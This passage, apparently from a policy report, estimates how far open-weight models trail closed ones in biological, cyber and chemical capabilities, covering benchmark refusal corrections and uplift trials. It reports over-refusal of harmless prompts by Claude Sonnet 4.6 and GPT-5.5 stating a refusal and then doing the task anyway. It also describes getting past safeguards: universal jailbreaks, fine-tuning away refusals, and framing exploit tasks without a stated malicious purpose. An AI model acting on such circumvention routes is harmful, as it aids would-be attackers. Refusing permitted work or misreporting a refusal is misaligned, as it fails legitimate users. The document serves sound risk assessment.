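A lag calculated from the BCI would also need a correction. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models score lower on the index than older ones from the same family, because their developers have taught them to refuse more biology questions or added filters. Suppose a closed model scored 140, and its successor could have scored 150 but refused so many questions that it got only 138. An open-weight model with a score of 141 would appear to have overtaken both, although it would still be nine points behind the newer model in ability. (These numbers are invented.)

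In the same article, SecureBio compares models' biological and cyber abilities and expects biological abilities to follow a similar path to cyber abilities. If the two rise together because both depend on general reasoning and skill with software tools, the lags measured elsewhere are a sensible starting point for estimating the lag in biology. But individual models can still be uneven, as Kimi K3 was, so the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured on cyber tasks is not an estimate for biology either.

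### What refusals do to the scores

Refusals distort test results more in biology than in most other subjects, because closed models are trained not to answer the questions that best test dangerous knowledge. If evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, the models that refuse most will seem to know less than they do.

On Screening Evasion, this would give Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a score of zero. Qwen3.5 would then be ahead of three of the four closed models from early 2026, and readers could easily conclude that open-weight models had almost closed the gap. The two open-weight models rarely refused anything in ABC-Bench, so the error always makes the lag look shorter.

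SecureBio therefore also reports refusal-corrected scores, which count only the questions that a model answered. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 right, its raw score is 30% and its refusal-corrected score is 75%. The correction keeps evaluators from mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability. It works well when a model refuses few questions, or when the refused questions are no harder or easier than the rest.

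Neither condition holds for Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90% of HPCT. On the few questions it did answer, it had a higher score than GPT-5.5. But those were presumably the questions that looked least dangerous, and nobody knows how it would have done on the others. The range of possible scores is easy to calculate:

- lowest possible score = refusal-corrected score × share of questions answered
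- highest possible score = lowest possible score + share of questions refused

If a model refuses 90% of the questions on a test and gets 70% of the rest right, its score had it answered every question could be anywhere from 7% to 97%, so the result can't be used to calculate a lag.

The range of possible scores can be wide even when a model refuses much less. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of HPCT questions, and its refusal-corrected score was slightly higher than that of GPT-5.5, which refused almost none and scored 64.7%. If GPT-5.4's corrected score was 65%, it would have scored between 42% and 77% had it answered every question, so it could be well behind GPT-5.5 or well ahead of it.

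On WCB, refusals alone can make an open-weight model's lag uncertain by four months. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a refusal-corrected score of 56.2%, three points higher than GPT-5.5 in April 2026. But it refused about 16% of the questions, so its true score could be from 47% to 63%. If an open-weight model scored 53%, nobody could be sure whether closed models had reached that level by December or only in April.

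Deciding what counts as a refusal is also difficult. GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote that it couldn't help and then did much of the task anyway. On ABLE's planning task, it began by refusing in every run, yet it often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the marking criteria. SecureBio excludes every run that contains a refusal, so GPT-5.5 had a raw score above zero but no refusal-corrected score. In cases like this, the correction leaves out ability that the raw score reflected.

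Reading the answers doesn't solve the problem either. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours talking with GPT-5.5 and found its reasoning impressive, though it once misread a paper and didn't correct its false conclusion until they pointed out the error. They found GPT-5.5 hard to compare with GPT-5.4 because the two models had different restrictions.

The best remedy is to test a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, and the model then answered every VCT question, so its score of 52.0% is one of the more trustworthy biology results for a closed model. However, the model's trained refusals were still in place, and on most ABLE tasks they left too few answers to judge. Evaluators without special access could at least compare two models on just the questions both answered. That would be fair to both models, but it would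 leave out the most dangerous questions, where the lag matters most.

The raw score is still useful because it shows roughly what an ordinary user of a closed service gets. The corrected score estimates what the model could do without its safeguards. A defender who wants to know when that ability will be available for download needs to compare the closed model's corrected score with the open-weight model's full ability.

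### Biological design models

Some AI models are trained on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, and do one specialised job. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, and ProteinMPNN proposes protein sequences that should fold into a given shape. Researchers use such tools to develop medicines and vaccines, but someone could misuse them to alter a toxin or a virus.

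Most of these tools already have open weights. Many come from universities, which routinely publish their models. When the best model for a task has open weights from release, there is no lag, so defenders get no extra time to prepare.

But some companies, such as Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, don't give outsiders access to their latest models, according to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security think tank. These models may be better than anything public, but outsiders can't test them, so how far open-weight models lag behind them is unknown. NTI points out that this secrecy may prevent some misuse but also makes it harder for governments to know what such models can do. Other companies offer design services through a website without releasing the weights.

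A specialised model is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which tool to choose, how to prepare the data or how to judge the results. A general model can help with all of this, so its lag may matter more than the specialised model's. ABLE tests the two kinds of model together, but GPT-5.5 mostly refused. RAND, an American research institute, notes that few tests examine whether general models can select and use specialised biological tools. It has built one that asks models to choose suitable tools, both in plain questions and in specific design scenarios.

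Much of this work is running software, and NTI finds that coding agents have made computational biology easier. Open-weight models are comparatively strong at such work. Their lag could therefore be shorter in operating design tools than in troubleshooting experiments, but too few scores have been published to check this.

Open-weight developers could also deliberately weaken their models' biology abilities, as Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* doesn't mention a similar step for biology. If Moonshot took none, the model's knowledge of biology should have kept pace with its general ability.

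### Chemical, radiological and nuclear tasks

The public evidence doesn't support even a rough estimate of the lag for chemical weapons. TakeOverBench measures progress in this area with ChemBench, a test of chemistry knowledge. In April 2026, the best ChemBench score on TakeOverBench was still Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 66%, and nobody had updated the entry for 13 months. Without scores for newer closed models, we can't compare open-weight models with the frontier. ChemBench would also be a weak basis for estimating the lag, because most chemistry knowledge has nothing to do with weapons.

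Open-weight models do well on general science tests. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. Nearly all models score close to the maximum, so the test is of little use for judging which ones are behind, and it doesn't cover the practical problems of making or handling a dangerous substance.

Radiological and nuclear weapons have received even less public testing. SecureBio plans to extend BioTIER to chemical, radiological and nuclear topics, but that would show which questions models refuse, not how capable they are. Much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so the people best able to write a hard test often can't publish it or explain what a high score would mean. Governments may have private results, but outsiders can only infer the lag from general science or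 cyber tests, which weren't designed to measure these skills.

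## What can someone holding the weights do that a test score does not show?

People who hold a model's weights can use all of its ability in private, without refusals, and can train it to do more. Users of a closed model get only what its safeguards allow. An open-weight model that is six months behind in ability can therefore be the most useful model available to a malicious person. But people need hardware to run the model and skill to improve it, which limits who can do either.

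### Capability lag and access lag

The lags described so far are capability lags, which compare an open-weight model with the most that evaluators can get out of a closed one. For example, CAISI ran its capability tests on Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their developers' filters switched off. The public doesn't get these models without the filters, though the tested versions still had their trained refusals.

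An access lag compares the open-weight model with what an ordinary user can get from closed models while their safeguards are on. Suppose an evaluator gives three models the same 100 harmful tasks. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

| Model | Release date | Tasks solved with safeguards off | Tasks solved for an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed A | 1 March 2026 | 50 | 15 |
| Closed B | 1 July 2026 | 70 | 10 |
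| Open P | 1 September 2026 | 50 | 50 |

P's refusals don't count here because anyone who holds the weights can remove them. P matches A's full ability six months after A's release, so its capability lag is six months, and B can solve 20 more tasks than P. But no closed model has ever solved more than 15 of these tasks for an ordinary user. A malicious user would therefore choose P even though it is weaker than B, so there is no access lag.

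The access lag can be negative. If B's developer loosened its filters on 1 December, so that ordinary users could get B to complete 50 tasks, the closed service would have reached P's level three months after P, and the access lag would be minus three months.

This assumes that the safeguards hold. If someone finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) that unlocks everything A can do, the access lag again becomes as long as the capability lag. A partial jailbreak may not be enough. If one unlocked half of the tasks B blocks, B would complete 40 tasks, which is still fewer than P completes.

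The research group Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The developer of a closed model can fix a jailbreak after learning of it, so the access lag may change from week to week even if no one releases a new model.

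### How often models refuse dangerous biology questions

The best public measurements of refusals in biology come from SecureBio's BioTIER test. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by fifteen specialists with doctorates, running each prompt ten times per model. Models should refuse 398 of the prompts for general users, either because the answer could contribute to a catastrophe or because the prompt concerns legitimate research that is easy to misuse. The other 144 are harmless, though some come close to dangerous subjects.

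The table lists some of the models and the share of the 398 dangerous prompts that each of them refused. Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models on 2 July 2026, a few weeks after the first run.

| Model | Weights | First run | 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 96.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
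| gpt-oss-120b | open | 47.1% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 33.4% | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | open | 5.6% | |

No open-weight model refused even half of the dangerous prompts, while the most cautious closed model refused nearly all of them. The closed models varied widely, though, and in the first run Gemini 3.1 Pro refused slightly less often than gpt-oss-120b. Gemini's score rose by 28 points within weeks, as refusals by filters on Google's service went from none to almost all. GPT-5.5's score fell by 15 points over the same period, so an access lag calculated in May would have been out of date by July.

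Cautious models can also refuse legitimate users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. Most of the prompts it wrongly refused were close to dangerous subjects.

Someone whose request is refused can try another model. Marshall and colleagues call this "model shopping" but found that it was rarely necessary, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. Adding five more models raised the total to 388. The four closed models they tested in July answered about 60% between them, and Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total. SecureBio concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models give little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

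That conclusion depends on the model being capable. BioTIER records whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is right, so DeepSeek-V3.1's substantive answers may not help anyone. GLM-5.2 is more worrying because it is both permissive and knowledgeable. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. GLM-5.2 had the highest score, 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for human experts.

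Reflection AI also ran BioTIER on the 13 models, and three of them refused more than half of the dangerous prompts: Meta's Muse Glimmer (77.1%), Reflection AI's own Beam (64.6%) and gpt-oss-120b (61.3%). The other ten refused 35.9% or less. Developers can therefore train open-weight models to refuse much more often than most of these models do.

These scores are not directly comparable with SecureBio's. gpt-oss-120b scored 14 points higher in Reflection AI's test than in SecureBio's, although its weights were the same in both. Each test used a jury of three AI models to decide what counted as a refusal, but the juries differed, and Reflection AI's included gpt-oss-120b. Muse Glimmer's 77.1% therefore doesn't show that it is more cautious than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

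### The same model can refuse a question and accept the task

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's refusals depend heavily on how a request is framed. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and jailbreaking often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, which don't state a malicious purpose. It counted how many messages, up to 300, each model completed before the model or its filters stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused. This matters more to an attacker than the 30 refused requests, because the tasks are closer to an attacker's actual work and an attacker can easily leave out a malicious motive.

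In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. CAISI compared it with the public versions of the American models, which had filters on. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tried only prompts and didn't alter the model.

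SaferAI, a non-profit, measured both ability and refusals. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, The Next Web reports. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

On those cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 has a capability lag of a few months behind Opus 4.7 but no access lag, because the public version of Opus 4.7 would hardly help an attacker. However, the attacker could use whichever closed model refuses least, so a comparison with one cautious model doesn't establish the access lag behind closed models as a group.

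GLM-5.2 refused a third of BioTIER's dangerous prompts but none of SaferAI's biology tasks. These results are compatible because most BioTIER prompts ask for information that no general user should get, while SaferAI used dual-use tasks, which also have legitimate purposes. A model that refuses dangerous questions may still help with a dangerous project made up of ordinary steps.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

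Developers usually test the model they are about to release, but an attacker may use an altered version. In August 2025, before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They call this malicious fine-tuning and didn't release the resulting models.

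The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could train it much further. The researchers first made a version that almost never refused requests and found that it kept its general ability. They then trained more versions, on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking puzzles.

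They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 with its refusals removed, to represent what an attacker might get out of it by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. The biology-trained gpt-oss did as follows on OpenAI's four biology tests:

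| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | one point better | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | worse | no clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | worse | clearly better than all three |

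SecureBio's tests, which included the Virology Capabilities Test, gave a similar result. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about as high as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

A released model's score can understate its abilities, most clearly on the test with long written answers. As released, gpt-oss scored zero on this test because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above 20%, OpenAI's rough estimate for human experts. On finding errors in protocols, however, the model stayed below the experts even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that skill.

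The extra training did little to improve the model's cyberattack ability. Its scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, which could be due to chance, and every version scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of OpenAI's five cyber ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. In the cyber tests, gpt-oss never refused, even before the extra training, and browsing rarely helped. It failed mainly because of general weaknesses, such as stopping too soon or managing its time badly.

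Giving the model repeated attempts might have achieved more than training it did. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts unnoticed, but an intruder on a live network probably couldn't.

### How far OpenAI's conclusion holds

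OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. The model might contribute some new biological ability, but it wouldn't advance the frontier much, and on most of the biology tests at least one existing open-weight model had a similar score. This finding contributed to the decision to release the model.

The comparison with o3 supports that conclusion only if attackers can get round o3's safeguards. If they can't, the relevant baseline is the other open-weight models, and gpt-oss was ahead of them on some tests. But Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could get out of them, and gpt-oss may have added even less than they measured.

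The scores in OpenAI's study are out of date, because the leading models of 2026 are far more capable than o3 or any of the open-weight models tested. Kimi K3, for instance, has completed AISI's 32-step cyber range, while no model in the study could complete even an easy range without help.

The finding that extra training hardly improves hacking may also be out of date. GLM-5.3 is much better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits, and Z.ai attributes the gain to further training alone. This shows that a model's score at release can be far below what the same underlying model can reach with more training. Outsiders may not be able to do the same, though, because a developer knows its own model and has more resources than most attackers.

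OpenAI's conclusion also depends on when it made the comparison. Reflection AI rated the risk from Beam as "Limited" in November 2026, partly because Beam's abilities were similar to those of comparable open-weight models. By then the comparison included Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so a model could be much more dangerous than gpt-oss and still add little risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. Wallace and colleagues had warned about this, as Bengio and colleagues did later, and they want developers to consider a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds.

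### Has anyone repeated the study?

Tse and colleagues consider worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release. No study like OpenAI's appears to have been published for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, the open-weight models that matter most for the current lag.

Reflection AI tested Beam's biological abilities with the developer's recommended settings and describes no attempt to make the model more dangerous first. According to Axios, Z.ai planned to spend the two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights testing and strengthening its safety controls. Any controls on Z.ai's own service would not have come with the downloaded weights. Z.ai published no safety framework and no results on safeguards for GLM-5.2.

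The government evaluators' capability scores for GLM-5.2 apply to the model as Z.ai released it. CAISI tested no model with its trained refusals removed, and AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability.

When Meta released the weights of its Code World Model, it said it had left such tests out because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That is probably true of most malicious users, but it is a weak reason to skip the tests, because they can use a version that experts have altered.

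Because those studies are missing, the published lags may be longer than the true capability lags, since extra training can only raise the most that an attacker could get out of an open-weight model. The difference is probably small on cyber tasks where the models already refuse few requests, unless the attacker can train as effectively as Z.ai did. It could be larger in biology, where refusals and missing tools hid much of what gpt-oss could do.

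### Cost, hardware and skill

Open-weight models are cheap to use on narrow tasks, as well as on the long runs on cyber ranges priced earlier. AISI paired each open-weight model with the older closed model whose performance it had matched on narrow cyber tasks. AISI calculated the cost per task using only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Closed and open-weight model | Cost of one cyber range run | Cost per narrow task |
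|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could pay for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each run had a hypothetical, independent 2% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 76% of the time. A low price can therefore make up for poor reliability, but if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires, all 71 runs will fail.

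A difficult result can cost much more than a test run. The working Firefox exploits that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3 cost roughly $1,000 each by Epoch's estimate, which is still little money for a criminal group.

AISI's low figures use the prices that developers charge on their own services, where they can monitor and ban users. Running a large model privately requires hardware like the data-centre chips CAISI used for GLM-5.2 (Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300). Few individuals own such chips, but anyone with enough money can rent them from a cloud company.

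Even a model designed to need little computation can be too large for a home computer. Beam uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each piece of text, but all 501 billion have to be available. They take up about 250 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, and consumer graphics cards have a few tens of gigabytes of memory at most.

Smaller models do fit on a home computer. If Epoch AI's finding from August 2025 still holds, the models someone can run at home are up to a year behind the frontier, compared with about half a year for someone with access to a data centre. That finding covers general performance, and nobody has published a similar estimate for cyberattack or biology. Small models may be worse at carrying out long cyberattacks or recalling rare facts than their general scores suggest.

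Muse Glimmer, the most cautious model in Reflection AI's comparison, is also one of the easiest to run at home. Its 30 billion parameters would take up about 15 gigabytes at half a byte each. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers areas including chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Because the model is small enough for many people to run and alter, its high refusal rate is less reassuring than the same rate would be in a closed model.

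Skill limits what people can do with the weights beyond running them. Zhang describes potential attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The attacker in OpenAI's study has plenty of nearly all six. Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling some of their biology training data took more expertise than a beginner is likely to have.

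Beginners therefore depend on the altered versions that others publish. Many open-weight models already have public versions with the refusals removed. Versions trained to be better at a particular kind of attack would be harder to make, and a group that paid a million dollars for one might prefer not to share it.

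## Does matching a frontier model's score mean giving real help toward a mass-casualty attack?

A matching score shows that an open-weight model can answer the same questions, or complete the same computer tasks, as a closed model did some months earlier. It doesn't show that the model can help someone kill a large number of people, which depends on several further steps, with less evidence about each successive one. The largest laboratory trial so far found no significant benefit for beginners on its main measure, but it used closed models from mid-2025, which are less capable than the best open-weight models of late 2026.

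### The links between a score and an attack

For a biological weapon, the argument from score to danger has four links:

1. A model with a high score gives useful advice.
2. A person with useful advice succeeds in the laboratory.
3. A person who succeeds in the laboratory can make a weapon.
4. The weapon causes mass casualties.

Any of these links can fail, so the chance of an attack is a product (the vertical bar means "given"):

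P(mass casualties) = P(advice) × P(laboratory success | advice) × P(weapon | laboratory success) × P(mass casualties | weapon)

Suppose the four probabilities are 80%, 5%, 10% and 10% (invented numbers). Each person who tries then has a 4 in 10,000 chance of causing mass casualties. A better model that always gives useful advice raises this only to 5 in 10,000. If it also doubles the chance of laboratory success, the figure rises to 10 in 10,000.

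Test scores are mainly evidence about the first probability, which can't exceed 100%. If the later steps are the main obstacle, an open-weight model could close the score gap and add little danger. But the number of people who try matters too. If a free model that never refuses led ten times as many people to try, the expected number of attacks would be ten times higher, even if each person's chance of success stayed the same.

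### From a score to useful advice

In June 2025 Epoch AI reviewed how eight developers test their models for biological risk. Questions with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch found that a model which does badly on these questions probably poses little risk, but a good score is ambiguous because the questions leave out many complications of real work.

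Epoch considers the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than the other common tests because it targets practical laboratory knowledge. LAB-Bench includes questions that require models to find errors planted in published protocols, but an attacker could simply read the correct version. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge, but its questions reminded Epoch of a science quiz. Reflection AI found that GLM-5.3 correctly answered 78.2% of WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, the best result among 13 open-weight models. By Epoch's reasoning, that score is weak evidence that the model could help with chemical weapons.

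Developers also run more realistic tests, but they publish so little about them that outsiders can't interpret the results. In a planning trial for Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was apparently five times that, or 125%. Anthropic didn't explain whether a score could exceed 100%. Epoch accepts that publishing some details would help attackers, but doubts that this explains all the omissions.

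Even less was known about open-weight models. At the time of its review, Epoch found no information from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral on whether they had tested their models for biological risk. Developers' private tests can't be used to calculate a lag, because outsiders rarely learn how one company's model does on another company's test.

Most of these tests also score a single reply, whereas a real user can ask follow-up questions for hours. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this longer use. In the study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on difficult problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With closed models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, participants were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval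 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

According to the commentary *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so despite the multiplier, participants with models still got about five problems in six wrong. Only ten people, all without a scientific background, took the written and multiple-choice tests. The models alone often scored higher than the people using them, which suggests that beginners didn't use them as well as they could have.

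A model's score therefore overstates how much it helps a beginner, but some of the model's ability does carry over to the beginner's answers. There is no obvious reason why less would carry over from open-weight models. If the same share does, an open-weight model that matches the closed models of mid-2025 should improve a beginner's answers on similar problems by about as much as they did.

### From useful advice to laboratory success

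*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the second link with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many knew some theory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used safe substitutes, and nobody gave the participants protocols or technical help.

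The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without their safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
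| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, and the difference there could easily be due to chance. Only the last of the three differences is statistically significant.

Too few people finished the core tasks for the main comparison to show much, so Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned before seeing the data. They estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success rate, though the researchers put the probability that they helped at 85.5%. People with models also got further before failing. At 21 of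 the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of them had completed the step than of people without models.

### What a null result from 2025 shows

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, far above the roughly 6% they found. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. Active Site, which ran the trial, similarly concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that a large effect is unlikely and that measuring its size would take more participants.

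The trial included no open-weight models. Its most advanced models included GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, performed about as well as GPT-5 in April 2026, so open-weight models released before then were probably no more useful to beginners in a laboratory than the models in the trial. Stronger open-weight models have since been released, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and the trial's results don't rule out that these help more.

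There is some reason to expect that they would. SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out why the models had helped so little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes one task that began with planning on a computer, where a model should be most useful. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as getting an early part of this planning right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked.

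Twelve people completed the task. That is a success rate for the hands-on work of 21% among the 56, but 41% among the 29. So part of what had looked like a lack of manual skill was due to bad plans, often based on wrong advice from the models. The 41% may be too high for the group as a whole, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They predict that future trials will find more uplift. Better answers would have removed an obstacle that stopped some participants, so the recent rise in test scores has more practical meaning.

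Other obstacles had little to do with wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Two-fifths of the people with access to models never uploaded a photo of their work. People who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

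Researchers disagree about how much protection inexperience gives. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that this protection is weak because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, yet more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks.

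### Trials with open-weight models and with experts

The only published trial of current open-weight models appears to be a small one that Reflection AI ran in November 2026. Twenty people without a scientific background had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection AI's own model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored each plan against a checklist of 14 elements that a workable plan should contain.

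Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives beginners material help.

That conclusion is too strong because the trial had no internet-only group and so can't measure uplift. It does show that most beginners couldn't get a creditable plan from either model within five hours. But an attack needs only one capable user, so the person who scored 56 may matter more than the median of zero. Beam's frequent refusals may also have lowered its users' scores, since Reflection AI doesn't describe trying to remove them.

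The evidence on experts is even more limited. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that scientists from neighbouring fields could use models to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. People with laboratory skills have fewer steps left to complete, so even modest help could matter more to them than to a beginner.

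Early planning studies found little effect. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant improvement over the internet, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in quality between attack plans made with and without a model. Anthropic later reported a larger effect in its own planning trial with doctoral-level biologists, published with Mythos Preview. Participants scored an average of 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, but none of their plans was fully workable. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts, using either open-weight or closed models.

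Such trials are affordable but slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but the trial took a team of four more than a year. If open-weight models trail by about half a year, they will usually have caught up with the tested models by the time such a trial is published.

### From the laboratory to a weapon and casualties

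Hong and colleagues gave participants a laboratory and supplies, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one working project. A real attacker would have to find the laboratory and supplies and make the steps work together. Virologists quoted in Epoch's review point out that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to set up without anyone noticing. Epoch also gives the counterargument that many people already have access to one. So the third link is a serious barrier for a beginner working at home, but a much lower one for a trained biologist who works in a laboratory.

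Nobody can ethically test the last two links from start to finish, so analysts rely on history. Several experts interviewed in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines during rush hour in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. The group had a working chemical weapon and crowded trains, yet it killed far fewer people than it could have. A contagious pathogen could spread beyond where it was released, so the last link may be stronger for some biological weapons.

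There is also some evidence that violent groups use AI. According to University of Cambridge research reported by the Irish Times, members of the militant group Boko Haram used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes including designing explosive devices. DeepSeek was the only one whose developer is known mainly for open weights, so the group evidently didn't need to wait for open-weight models to catch up. But explosives are far easier to make than biological weapons, and knowing that members used the models doesn't tell us how much the models helped.

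### Measuring the lag by danger thresholds

Another approach is to start from the date a developer decided that a closed model might be dangerous, rather than from scores. Epoch's review finds that the main developers' capability thresholds were similar. The lower threshold, which OpenAI calls "High", covers meaningful help to people with few resources and a moderate scientific background. The higher one, "Critical", covers meaningful help to well-resourced experts.

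In July 2025 OpenAI treated a model as High in biology for the first time. This was ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and other tools. Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Adding a lag of three to seven months gives a rough date for an open-weight equivalent:

| Closed model | Date of the decision | Three months later | Seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|
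| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The closed models had really reached the threshold. Both companies acted as a precaution because they couldn't rule it out, so the true date may be later.
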